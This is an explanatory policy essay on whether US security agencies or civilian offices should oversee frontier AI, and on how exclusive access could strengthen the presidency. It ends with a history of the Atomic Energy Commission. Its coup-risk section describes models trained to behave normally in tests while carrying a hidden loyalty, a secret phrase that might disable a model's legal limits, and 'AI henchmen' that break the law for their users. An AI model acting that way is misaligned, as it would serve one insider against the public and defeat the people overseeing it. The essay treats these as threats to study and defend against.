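# Security agencies as overseers of frontier AI: the risk to limits on executive and surveillance power

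## Who oversees frontier AI, and what the worry about security agencies is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, most of which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the United States, several federal agencies share oversight of these models, largely through voluntary agreements and presidential orders. Until 2026 the government's main tester was a small civilian office in the Commerce Department. That year President Trump gave defence and intelligence bodies a much larger role. Critics fear that this change gives the executive branch privileged use of the most powerful systems, weakens the institutions that check executive power and makes domestic surveillance easier. Others answer that a civilian agency in the same role could cause much the same problems.

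In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours (Defense One, 2026). The account is second-hand, but other developers have since introduced models with similar skills. When a company finishes such a model, which part of government sees it first, and what else is that part allowed to do with it?

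AI differs from most products that governments test because a security agency that tests it may also want to use it. The federal road-safety agency wrecks a car when it crash-tests it, but a model that finds holes in networks still works after the test and is very valuable to an agency whose job is to break into foreign networks.

### The jobs inside the word "oversight"

Testing is the most familiar form of oversight. Engineers set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and record how far it gets. Developers often give testers a version with reduced safeguards or none, as *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports they do for the Commerce Department. They do this because testers learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses to try. Any serious tester therefore ends up with a version of the model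 that the public never gets, whichever department they work for.

Someone also has to decide how capable a model must be before it needs special handling. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models cross a classified threshold for hacking ability. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) grants that secrecy has a purpose, since a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she says it also prevents smaller companies, academics and journalists from finding out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

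Another issue is access, meaning who may use the model before everyone else does. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that an agency might use a model through a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government environment, or receive it only for security testing. A company can monitor its own service and cut a customer off, but it can see much less of what happens with a copy on government machines. Someone must also choose the "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get a powerful model early so that they can repair their own systems.

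A government that tests AI models can choose not to publish the results. The Commerce Department's testers used to release their assessments, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a June 2026 letter that outside researchers and businesses benefit from them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His example was research that exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that analysts doubt such sharing would continue with security agencies in control.

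The Commerce Department's testing office has had almost no power to stop a release or punish a company. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that nobody at an AI company has a legal duty to listen to the office. When the administration forced Anthropic to pull back models in June 2026, it used export controls, which are a Commerce Department power. The most coercive oversight tool therefore belonged to a civilian department, but the office with the technical knowledge had only a peripheral role in its use.

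A "lead overseer" combines several of these jobs: testing models, deciding which need scrutiny and controlling who sees the results. An agency can do one of them well without doing the others. Hardly anyone wants security agencies shut out altogether, so the dispute is about whether they should combine these jobs.

### The agencies

- The **NSA** is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-making agency. It intercepts foreign communications and also protects military and classified networks, so it has both offensive and defensive uses for a model that can hack.
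- The **Pentagon**, or Defense Department (the administration prefers "Department of War"), is the NSA's parent and a buyer of AI in its own right.
- The **Director of National Intelligence (DNI)** coordinates the US intelligence agencies and advises the president. The current director, Jay Clayton, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, which is drafting recommendations on AI oversight for the president, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported.
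- The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of hospitals, banks and utilities to defend theirs. The administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that often criticises executive power.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's testing office. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute, and the administration changed its name again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

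The NSA, the Pentagon and the DNI's office are security agencies. CISA and CAISI are civilian agencies, but civilian status doesn't by itself make them independent. Both answer to the president through a cabinet secretary.

### The worry

The argument against a security lead begins with privileged access, meaning use of a model earlier, with fewer safeguards or on better terms than Congress, courts, rivals or the public have. The job of lead overseer brings some of this access. The fear is that an executive with exclusive use of very capable AI would depend less on the many officials who can now refuse an order. Thirty days of early access, the most that the executive order provides for, would matter little on its own if everybody then received the same model. The argument is stronger where an agency keeps an unrestricted version after the release, or where no public release follows, as when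 Anthropic withheld the first version of Mythos from the public.

Privileged access would be less troubling if outsiders could see what officials did with it. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and leaves the public unable to obtain the results by request. However, a president cannot repeal freedom-of-information law by leaving it out of an order, and Congress can send in its auditors without his invitation. The obstacle for outsiders is classification, and a security agency classifies far more of its work than a standards office does. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, adds that secrecy keeps lawmakers and the public from learning when AI models make mistakes.

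The worry about security agencies overseeing AI is most concrete for ordinary people when it concerns domestic surveillance, but this is also where the argument needs the most support. Intelligence agencies already collect more than their staff can read. According to remarks that Defense One (2026) reported in September, analysts will probably soon use AI to compare scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. Some of that information concerns Americans, because collection aimed at foreigners also picks up the people they talk to. Yet an agency does not have to oversee AI to use it this way, since it can buy a model like any other customer.

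Oversight might add to a security agency's leverage over AI companies. In May 2026 officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a planned classified contract between Anthropic and the government would keep the company's model from being used on Americans' data. The strength of a contractual restriction like this depends on how freely the company can bargain, and when a company bargains with the NSA, the agency's director also rules on its next model.

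Security agencies already raise a worry about dual roles, in which one body judges a technology while also buying, using or promoting it. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models". Three days after the executive order, a presidential memorandum told the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of this is improper. Agencies with a defensive mission need good tools, and people who use a model every day may judge it better than people who only test it. But an evaluator that wants the product has a reason to favour a cooperative supplier and to be hard on one that insists on limits. It may also prefer not to disclose a software flaw that its own hackers could use.

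### The reply

Civilian agencies also answer to the president, who can give them orders and replace their leaders. They face pressure from the industry they examine, often with less money and staff to withstand it. Some of them, especially the Department of Homeland Security, gather and search data about Americans.

An overseer can be "captured" in two ways. In industry capture, it comes to serve the companies it oversees, perhaps because it relies on them for information, goodwill or its employees' next jobs. In political capture, it comes to serve the politicians above it. A remedy for one may not fix the other, and may even worsen it. Moving an agency closer to the White House might help it resist a company but make it easier for the president to control. Making the agency independent of the president would not end its reliance on companies if it can test only the models they volunteer.

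CAISI is open to both political and industry pressure. It serves as the industry's main point of contact in government, which is a kind of dual role. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November 2026 CAISI officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics of that arrangement feared that it would invite political interference and that officials would soften findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being near the president might bring the tiny office more attention and money.

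Reformers often propose a commission with members from both parties, but this protects against political capture less than it seems to. President Trump removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, the subject of *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026). Security agencies are vulnerable too. The Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025.

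The case for involving the security agencies is that they have expertise the others lack. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thinks the intelligence agencies should obviously help assess models because of their deep expertise in cybersecurity, but he does not support giving them control of the whole process. AI companies also worry that models could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, which the NSA does not specialise in. Senator Budd likewise praises the NSA's expertise and asks that it work alongside CAISI.

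That middle position seems sound, but it leaves open who would decide when the two disagree, and who could publish. It also implies that critics need to show that a civilian lead would have made misuse less likely or easier to discover, and not only that a security agency could misuse its position, which is easy to show.

### The checks

Discovery depends on institutions that are outside the overseer's chain of command, or at least partly protected from it. Each of these institutions has a known weakness when the subject is secret.

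- **Congressional committees** can demand briefings, hold hearings and withhold money. The intelligence committees see classified material but cannot freely repeat it, and a lone senator such as Budd can do little more than ask. Much depends on who holds the majority: Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities that voters chose in November 2026 to investigate AI companies.
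- **The surveillance court**, formally the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviews the rules for some intelligence collection, mostly in secret and often after hearing only the government's side. It can appoint an outside adviser, and this can matter: Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) traces limits on sharing Americans' identities to a risk that such an adviser had raised. The court has no general authority over AI testing.
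- **Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside agencies, with access to secret records and a duty to report to Congress. The president can remove them. Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir (2026), in *The Anti-Corruption Tracker*, record a wider erosion of such oversight within the executive branch.
- **The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** examines counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. President Trump fired two members without cause, as James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, recounts. Their lawyer argued before a federal appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. The board's staff still issued a substantial report on surveillance in spring 2026.
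- **Ordinary courts** can block unlawful action, but only after someone shows a concrete injury, which is difficult when the action is secret. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. Executive Order 14409, like most such orders, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.
- **Freedom-of-information law** lets anyone request federal records. Its exemptions include properly classified material and companies' trade secrets, and the test results of an unreleased model could easily fall under both.
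- **The press** can reach what formal requests cannot, usually through officials who speak anonymously and risk their jobs by doing so. The public learned that way that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing.

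## The argument that exclusive access to AI concentrates executive power

Privileged access is most worrying when it becomes exclusive, so that a few people have very capable AI and nobody able to oppose them has anything close. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI. They argue that such AI could let a small group, or just one person, seize power illegitimately, even in established democracies. They mostly consider systems that outperform human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, so their case is a forecast with no past example to support it.

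### Three routes to a seizure of power

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the military, where competition with foreign rivals could push commanders to deploy autonomous weapons before they have proper safeguards. A head of state who controlled enough of these weapons could carry out a coup that human soldiers would refuse to join. Loyal AI in civilian ministries would increase his power more slowly, by helping him watch his opponents and target them for punishment.

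The report's next risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which someone deliberately trains a model to behave normally in tests and serve them later. The person most likely to do this is the head of an AI company or an insider with access to the training process. The government would buy the model without knowing about the loyalty and install it in its weapons or networks, where whoever planted the loyalty could exploit it. If the company used that model to help build later models, those models might inherit the loyalty.

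A small group with exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's could also design new weapons without a large human workforce that might reveal the project. It could hack into the military's existing automated weapons, or use AI to plan a political takeover by finding gaps in constitutional law. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because the AI could advise a leader on how to install loyal systems or help an executive hide a system's loyalty from auditors.

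The report recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts and the documents that define a model's behaviour. It also recommends that independent groups test whether the model follows those rules and look for hidden loyalties, and that the company's security hold even against its own executives. Developers should also share their most capable systems with several independent parties, according to the report. Its recommendations for governments are to buy military AI from more than one supplier, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

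Putting a security agency in charge of oversight most directly affects exclusive access, because managing access is part of the overseer's job and a security agency can keep much of it secret. Whether the government staffs its offices with obedient AI depends on budgets and purchasing across dozens of departments, which a lead overseer doesn't run. Hidden loyalties begin inside the company that trains the model, and a good overseer might catch them.

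The present American arrangement is well short of exclusive access. The developer still has its model, trusted partners can receive it too, and several companies make models of similar ability. The argument applies fully only if one model becomes far more capable than the rest and the government keeps it from everyone else.

A developer could hold the same exclusive access, and would have it first, which is why Davidson and his co-authors take the threat from company executives as seriously as the threat from presidents. A government overseer with its own experts can reduce the danger from executives because somebody outside the company then knows what the model can do. This is a good reason for strong government testing, including by the NSA. But such testing doesn't protect against the president, because the overseer works for him. Guarding against both would require also giving access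 to a party that works for neither, such as Congress's auditors.

Wider access is also dangerous, because a model that can break into government networks is useful to criminals too, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) leaves to further research how to balance preventing misuse against the risk of concentrating power in the government. Much of this conflict disappears if independent access doesn't mean public release. Giving access to a few institutions with vetted staff and secure connections would add far less risk than releasing a model that anyone could download, and those institutions could still tell Congress what an agency was able to do.

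The head of an intelligence agency with the world's best AI also still commands no army, and most military units still depend on people. Hacking is the most likely way for an agency head to gain control of military forces, and Senator Warner's second-hand account of Mythos breaking into classified systems makes that less far-fetched than it was in 2025. But being able to read a network is far from being able to direct the forces connected to it. The argument is weak as a near-term prediction of a coup, but much stronger for abuses that depend more on paperwork and silence than on soldiers.

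### Replaced cooperation

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI can do some of an official's job. Presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for decades without being able to govern alone, partly because they still needed officials to do the work. A president who wants to use the tax authorities against his opponents needs people to choose the targets, pull the records and open the audits, and lawyers to defend the audits. Each of these people can refuse, stall or call a reporter, but he no longer needs their cooperation if software does their work.

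The legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter write that officials resist illegal orders because the law protects those who refuse, a later administration may prosecute those who obey, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. AI systems have none of these incentives by default, and the scholars expect the government to want systems that are as obedient as possible.

An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI takes over the work of 17 of them and the other three are as likely to refuse as before, the probability that all three comply is 0.9^3, or about 73%.

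Officials who work together don't really decide independently. They get the same legal advice, fear the same superiors and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time the mood in government is fearful and each official refuses with probability 0.02, and that the rest of the time each refuses with probability 0.18. The average is still 0.1, but the results change:

| How officials decide | All 20 comply | All 3 comply |
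|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 73% |
| Under a shared mood, fearful half the time | 34% | 75% |
| All follow the same lead | 90% | 90% |

Replacing officials with AI therefore removes much more protection where they judge for themselves than where fear or a purge has already made them compliant. If a president could handpick all 20 officials so that each refused with probability 0.02, all of them would comply about 67% of the time without any AI.

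The calculation also assumes that one refusal stops the order, which often isn't true. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line fired the prosecutor. The refusals still hurt Nixon, because the public learned of them at once and Congress turned further against him.

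Leaks are harder to get around than refusals, since a president can replace someone who refuses but cannot take back a document that a newspaper has printed. O'Keefe and his two co-authors list scandals that insiders exposed, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Government AI will not leak by default, because engineers will build it to protect secrets. O'Keefe and his co-authors think officials may give AI their most controversial work for this reason.

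On the other hand, AI might leave better evidence than people do, because software can log every instruction it receives, while an official may destroy a memo or never write one. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose research on systems that would automatically report to congressional committees or comply with subpoenas. But an executive that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for this feature, so Congress would have to require it.

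This is still a warning about the future, since the same three scholars wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced AI had yet to transform the work of the executive branch. A government could also replace officials' cooperation without exclusive access, by automating its offices with a model that anyone can buy. Exclusive access makes the problem worse because Congress, journalists and opposition lawyers then lack comparable tools for finding out what the government has done.

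### A secret system that nobody can fully explain

Security agencies add a problem that a civilian office has to a much smaller degree, which Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the "double black box". In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) explains that national security decisions are already among the least transparent a government makes, and that AI deepens the problem because people struggle to understand how it reaches its results. The outer box is secrecy and the inner box is the opacity of the model. An investigator with a security clearance can get past the secrecy and still be unable to say why the system flagged a particular person.

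In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's account of the consequences inside government. An agency's lawyers may be unable to find out what data a model learned from, especially when a contractor trained it, and without that information they cannot judge whether its use is lawful. Members of Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they might not realise there is anything to investigate.

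The speed of AI makes executive power harder still to check. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on several ways AI could strengthen the presidency, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a military AI that detects a foreign probe of the power grid and disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes. Officers learn of it afterwards, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from the news. A right to be informed may not be a check in such cases, because the information may arrive too late. Deeks raised a similar concern in a March 2026 lecture, reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). She warned that a clash between defensive tools, which must react faster than people can, could grow into a conflict almost by accident.

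Putting the Commerce Department rather than the NSA in charge of oversight would reduce secrecy, but it would not make the models easier to explain. A civilian standards office can discuss its methods in public and let outside scientists repeat its tests. It can do so only as long as the president permits it, as the White House showed when it told CAISI to stop publishing.

Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk uses of AI in national security, modeled on the rules for covert action. Handrinos reports that the president would have to approve such uses. This wouldn't stop a president who wanted to abuse the system, but he could no longer blame a subordinate or an algorithm. According to Patel, the proposal also includes regular reports to Congress and a joint committee on AI. Patel doubts that the covert-action model fits, because a covert operation is a distinct event, while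 an AI system may run all day and produce a great many results. Congress would need to decide which results to include in the reports and whether its members could understand them.

Patel is more hopeful about mandatory disclosure. Congress already requires officials to review important rulings of the surveillance court for release. The public has learned from the redacted versions how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. She would apply the same requirement to rulings about AI. She had little faith in technology companies as a check, since they were urging the government to adopt their products. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms, which was at least one exception.

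### AI and the unitary executive

Under the unitary executive theory, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. Lawyers have mostly argued over whether he may fire the heads of agencies. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota and once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thinks practical limits on the president's control have mattered more than legal ones. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom don't know what he wants or quietly avoid doing it.

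Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove the limit on how many issues a president can personally direct. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his preferences well. Agencies could then run every memo and proposed rule through it. A president might have firm opinions on 20 or 30 issues at most, but the model would also predict his views on organic food labels or rural broadband, and his staff could check a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. Rozenshtein calls this a "cognitive proxy". As an early sign, he points to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team of 2025, which he says used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email.

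His other mechanisms expand what a president can do. Dangerous AI in foreign hands could justify emergency powers that never lapse, automated enforcement could remove the leniency that results from limited staff, and personalised government messages could drown out criticism. The double black box would hide much of the national security work. Emergency powers matter for the choice of overseer because the president's own AI systems might soon help decide what counts as a threat. If a security agency were the only body able to judge how dangerous a model was, Congress and the courts would have little basis for disputing its judgment.

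Supporters of the unitary theory can reply that this control is democratic, because voters elect the president but not the officials who delay his instructions. The Supreme Court has reasoned along these lines, and bureaucratic resistance can block lawful policies that a majority wants. Rozenshtein answers that expert dissent and professional independence may be part of what protects the country from tyranny. Both sides have a point. Dissent and independence slow lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, and the cognitive proxy would remove both kinds of delay.

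DiNapoli (2026) discussed the cognitive proxy in a response to Rozenshtein and considered how a model centred on the Oval Office could affect presidential decision-making, official records and the constitutional limits on executive power. Records seem especially important because a court or committee may need to know whether the president made a decision or a model predicted that he would.

However, very little of this depends on who oversees frontier AI. Rozenshtein says the email project used a freely available model, which its maker could not withdraw. Moving the testing of frontier models to a civilian agency would not prevent a president from building a proxy with older or open models. The unitary-executive argument is a good reason to worry about how the government uses AI, but it is a much weaker argument against making a security agency the lead overseer, except where secrecy hides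 what the president's systems are doing.

### One AI project or several

An older debate about merging AI companies' work helps show when access becomes exclusive. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar with Tom Davidson, discusses whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work.

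A single AI project would concentrate power in several ways. It would have more resources than any one competitor has now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. Without rivals, it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also probably become closer to the government, because a president can follow one project more closely than five.

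There is a serious case for a single project. It would end the race between Western companies, a race that may lead them to cut corners on safety. It could also have the government's best security, making it harder for criminals or foreign states to steal a model. But it would be a more attractive target, and China might respond by speeding up its own work. Forethought considers the overall balance very unclear, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

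This argument doesn't directly apply to a security agency that tests models from several companies, because such an agency is not a single project. But its point about competition still holds. If several companies sell models of similar ability, early access to one of them gives an agency only a short head start. The head start would last only if the agency could keep its own copies while holding back every company's release.

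Forethought also notes that a central project could include safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a later government could reverse these policies more easily than it could abolish competition between firms. For the same reason, promises about an overseer are a weaker safeguard than a rival company with a comparable model. A president can order the NSA to share its findings with CAISI or to delete its copies of a model, but he or his successor can withdraw the order.

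### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Designers might be able to restore some of the refusals that automation removes. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, defined as systems that do computer tasks as competently as human experts, to obey human laws. A shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. It uses a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders an elite military unit to assassinate a rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI henchman.

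O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan focus on the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and policing. Under their proposal, Congress would fund AI agents for these jobs only if the government first proved, using a specified test, that the agents followed a core set of laws. The law would also have to change, because it now places duties on people and an AI system is not a person. They would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether this idea is workable and finds an analogue in Spanish law.

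In the illustrative case of the 20 officials, an argument that persuades one copy of the model will probably persuade all 17, so the copies would not act as independent judges. The chance that all 17 people it replaced would comply with the unlawful order is 0.9^17, or about 17%, so the model would have to refuse about 83% of the time to give as much protection. If it refused 95% of the time, it would do better than those people, and the chance that it and the three remaining officials would all comply would fall to about 4%. Law-following AI could therefore in principle be a stronger check than a human bureaucracy. But a user can keep rewording a request until the model agrees, which is harder to do with an official, who is likely to remember the first attempt.

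It is difficult to test whether an AI agent will obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that a secret phrase doesn't switch its limits off. Custody of the models also matters, because an agency that kept a test version with reduced safeguards could use it in place of the law-following one. Davidson and his co-authors want strict control over access to models without guardrails for much the same reason. A civilian tester would need equally strict controls, although it would have fewer operations in which to use the model.

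Someone also has to decide what the law requires. Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has an important say, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter worry that it could approve harmful uses of AI in biased opinions. If a model follows those opinions, a president with cooperative lawyers can get around its refusals. If it doesn't, a company's product is overriding the president's lawyers, and the courts might find that this intrudes on the president's authority to interpret the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe they have good answers to that objection but admit that their constitutional argument needs more work.

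The proposal also cannot stop a president from concentrating power lawfully. Rozenshtein believes that the mechanisms he describes, including the cognitive proxy and the mass enforcement of minor offences, fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. A model that always followed the law would help a president use all of them unless Congress or the courts changed the law first.

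## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The United States gave a civilian agency far more control over a dangerous technology than CAISI has ever had over AI. From 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners, ran the country's nuclear laboratories and factories and held the finished bombs. If civilian leadership is enough to limit secrecy and executive power, it should have done so at the AEC.

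### From military to civilian control

In autumn 1945 Congress considered the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have let serving military officers hold the top posts in atomic energy. It set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Enrico Fermi accepted the bill, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it because they had tolerated military control only for the war and wanted to exchange research freely again. They lobbied Congress, and President Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society.

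Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill, which put a civilian commission in charge, as the scientists wanted, and encouraged them to share information. After a spying incident in February 1946, Congress tightened the bill's secrecy provisions and passed it as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Such data stayed secret unless the AEC decided that publishing it was safe, so a physicist's new idea could be secret before any official had seen it. Someone who disclosed restricted data to harm the country could face 20 years in prison or even death. These penalties were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated.

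### Who held the bombs

"Custody" meant physical possession of the weapons. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC kept the bombs until the president directed it to deliver them to the armed forces, so generals could not use a bomb he had not released.

On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman to transfer the whole atomic stockpile to the military. According to Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear weapons, Forrestal argued that divided control might cause confusion in a surprise attack and that crews couldn't rely on a weapon they had never handled. He also argued that the military could spread the bombs out for faster delivery and that its experience would help scientists improve the designs. The same argument from experience supports a large NSA role in AI.

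The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, replied that only his staff had the expertise to handle the bombs safely, and that the larger issue was whether control should be civilian or military. Truman agreed. He told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because its victims were women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request. In a public statement, he called custody a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948).

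Lilienthal could cite the AEC's expertise because Congress had transferred the wartime laboratories and their staff to it. In AI, the NSA knows more about hacking than civilian agencies do, so a government that wanted a civilian agency to lead, as the AEC did, would have to transfer experts to it as well as legal authority.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons didn't last. In 1951 Truman let the military move nine complete weapons to Guam, and in 1952 he approved a plan for it to hold all the weapons stored overseas and some at home. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, attributes the change to fear of a sudden attack and to new "sealed-pit" designs, which made it impractical to store a bomb's nuclear core separately. The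 1946 Act already let a president transfer as many weapons as he wished, so Congress didn't have to amend it.

### Sole presidential authority

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that nuclear weapons permanently changed the presidency. In his account, a president who could destroy whole nations on his own authority came to seem entitled to lesser powers too, the secrecy that protected the bomb spread through the rest of government, and Congress was left with little say. Powers (2010), a sympathetic reviewer, considers control of information the most significant of the further powers Wills describes.

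Wills traces the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack back to the 1946 Act. However, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the relevant clause concerns custody, not who may order an attack. Truman claimed that authority himself. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff told the head of the bomb project not to release another bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. The National Security Council put the rule into a top-secret policy paper in September 1948. The rule has never come from a statute, although Truman's White House claimed in 1950 that it did.

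Truman wanted to stop the military from using the bomb too readily, so his policy let only the president decide whether to use it. Congress had no part in the decision, and "civilian control" therefore meant presidential control. A president could likewise keep control of AI oversight after moving it from the NSA to the Commerce Department.

Other reviewers doubt that the bomb explains as much as Wills thinks. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, suggests that the memory of Pearl Harbor and the rivalry with the Soviet Union might have centralised power without it. Westbrook (2010), in *Arming the president*, notes that the Pentagon was finished in 1943 and that American leaders had already adopted a very broad idea of national security. The reviewer in the London Review of Books adds that presidents often acted aggressively because they feared that Congress and voters would think them weak.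 Lyndon Johnson, for example, escalated the war in Vietnam before the 1966 elections, a decision that isolation from Congress can't explain.

These objections are convincing against the idea that a single weapon created the modern presidency, but weaker against the narrower claim that secrecy and speed made it easy to leave Congress out. Perkovich himself accepts that Congress's power to authorise war is hard to reconcile with a launch decision that a president must make in five minutes.

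### Fallout and human experiments

The AEC also used secrecy to protect itself. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the wartime bomb project, and then for the AEC, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost certainly without the consent of most of them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, described these injections in its 1995 final report and found that AEC officials had kept some records of human experiments secret because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. The Defense Department and civilian health agencies also sponsored radiation experiments, so the abuse was not limited to either security or civilian agencies.

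Nuclear testing gave the AEC another reason to reassure the public, because it ran the tests in Nevada and also told nearby residents how dangerous the tests were. In a 1957 booklet, it advised them not to worry about fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosions. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered compensation to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers.

The fallout dispute reached newspapers, political campaigns and congressional hearings. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010), explains that the dispute also exposed how little scientists knew about low doses of radiation. Independent expert committees lowered their recommended limits, although they said they had no evidence that the old limits had been dangerously high. The AEC then tightened its own rules.

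Outsiders could challenge the AEC on fallout because it landed on their towns and they could measure it. They had no similar way to discover what doctors had injected into patients. If an agency misused an AI model on a classified network, outsiders would probably have as little evidence of it as they had of the injections.

### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and told the AEC both to encourage a commercial industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. The AEC also continued to make weapons. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not reconcile these jobs, and that prioritizing weapons and promotion gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety.

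In 1956, for example, a group of utilities asked the AEC for permission to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Before the commission had decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

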